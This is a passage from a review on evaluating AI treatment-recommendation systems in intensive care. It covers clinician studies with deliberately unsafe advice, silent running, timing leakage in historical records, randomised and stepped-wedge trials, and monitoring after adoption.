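Other studies tested how doctors respond to the advice without using real patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, including some where the AI Clinician's doses resembled the original doctors' and others where only one of the two drugs matched. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians examined a mannequin in each of six sepsis cases and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Some of the AI advice was deliberately unsafe. In an earlier test of the cases with other doctors, 93% of the judgements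 matched the intended safe or unsafe labels.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that nobody knows the right treatment for an individual sepsis patient, so the study used "unsafe" to mean advice that most clinicians would consider inappropriate. This kind of test can show whether doctors reject advice that looks wrong to other doctors. But a system meant to improve on current practice will sometimes give advice that looks wrong but is better than what doctors would normally do. The doctor then has to tell a valuable surprise from a harmful one, possibly without any explanation, which the paper calls the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

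### From records to routine care

*Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends testing a policy first by retrospective evaluation, then by silent running, then in studies of how staff use the system, and finally in a randomised comparison. The review found that no learned policy for weaning patients off heart pumps had reached even silent running.

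#### Silent running

Silent running, also called shadow mode, exposes a timing error that is easy to miss in old records. A blood sample taken at 8:00 may produce a result at 9:30, but the database may list the result under 8:00. A model run on these records can therefore use the result 90 minutes before any doctor could have known it, while a live system has to wait for it. If the model's recommendations or forecasts are noticeably worse in silent running than on the historical data, the historical data may have included information from the future.

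Silent running also lets researchers test the complete system, including any filter on its doses and any rule for deferring to doctors. They can measure how often it would interrupt staff and how often its recommendations differ from staff decisions.

#### Advice that clinicians can reject

Once clinicians see the system's advice, the treatment policy includes their decisions about which recommendations to accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 recommendations differ from what the doctors had planned, and that 60 would help the patient and 40 would do harm. If doctors accept 70% of the helpful ones and 30% of the harmful ones, patients get 42 improvements and 12 harmful changes. If doctors can't tell helpful from harmful and accept half of each, patients get 30 improvements and 20 harmful changes. If doctors reject all 100, the system has no effect on treatment.

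Allowing doctors to reject advice therefore protects patients only to the extent that doctors can recognise bad advice. A high acceptance rate, like the 90.2% in the insulin trial, may mean that the advice was good, that it was close to what the doctors would have done anyway, or that they had stopped checking it.

#### A randomised comparison

Randomly assigning patients to treatment with or without the system removes the confounding that affects historical records. But if one doctor treats both groups, what the doctor learns from the system may change how they treat the patients assigned to go without it. Hospitals can avoid this with a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which whole units start using the system in a random order.

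Such trials have to be large when the expected benefit is small. The diuretic policy of Lee and colleagues was estimated to lower mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 70,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial limited to patients in the two unusual states, where the estimated fall was from 3.8% to 2.2%, would need about 3,600. A stepped-wedge trial would usually need more, because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes.

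A trial should also count harms separately. In one randomised trial, a heart pump used after a heart attack reduced deaths within 180 days but increased serious complications, including bleeding and loss of blood flow to a limb.

#### Monitoring after adoption

A successful trial applies to the patients, drugs and staff of its time, so watching for later changes in mortality is necessary, but it is slow. Suppose a hospital treats 500 patients a month and 31 of them (6.2%) normally die. If mortality rose to 7.2%, five more patients would die each month, but the monthly count already varies by about five through chance. The extra deaths would take around five months to add up to twice the random variation in total deaths over the same period.

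Changes in practice often show up before deaths increase, so a new drug, a revised guideline, a different laboratory test or a sudden rise in rejected recommendations is a reason to check the policy. The hospital may then need to return to silent running.

If doctors follow the system almost every time once it is adopted, new records will also include few patients who received other treatments. A model retrained on those records may be unable to detect that an alternative has become better. Continuing to randomise between treatments that doctors consider equally good would preserve some evidence about the alternatives.
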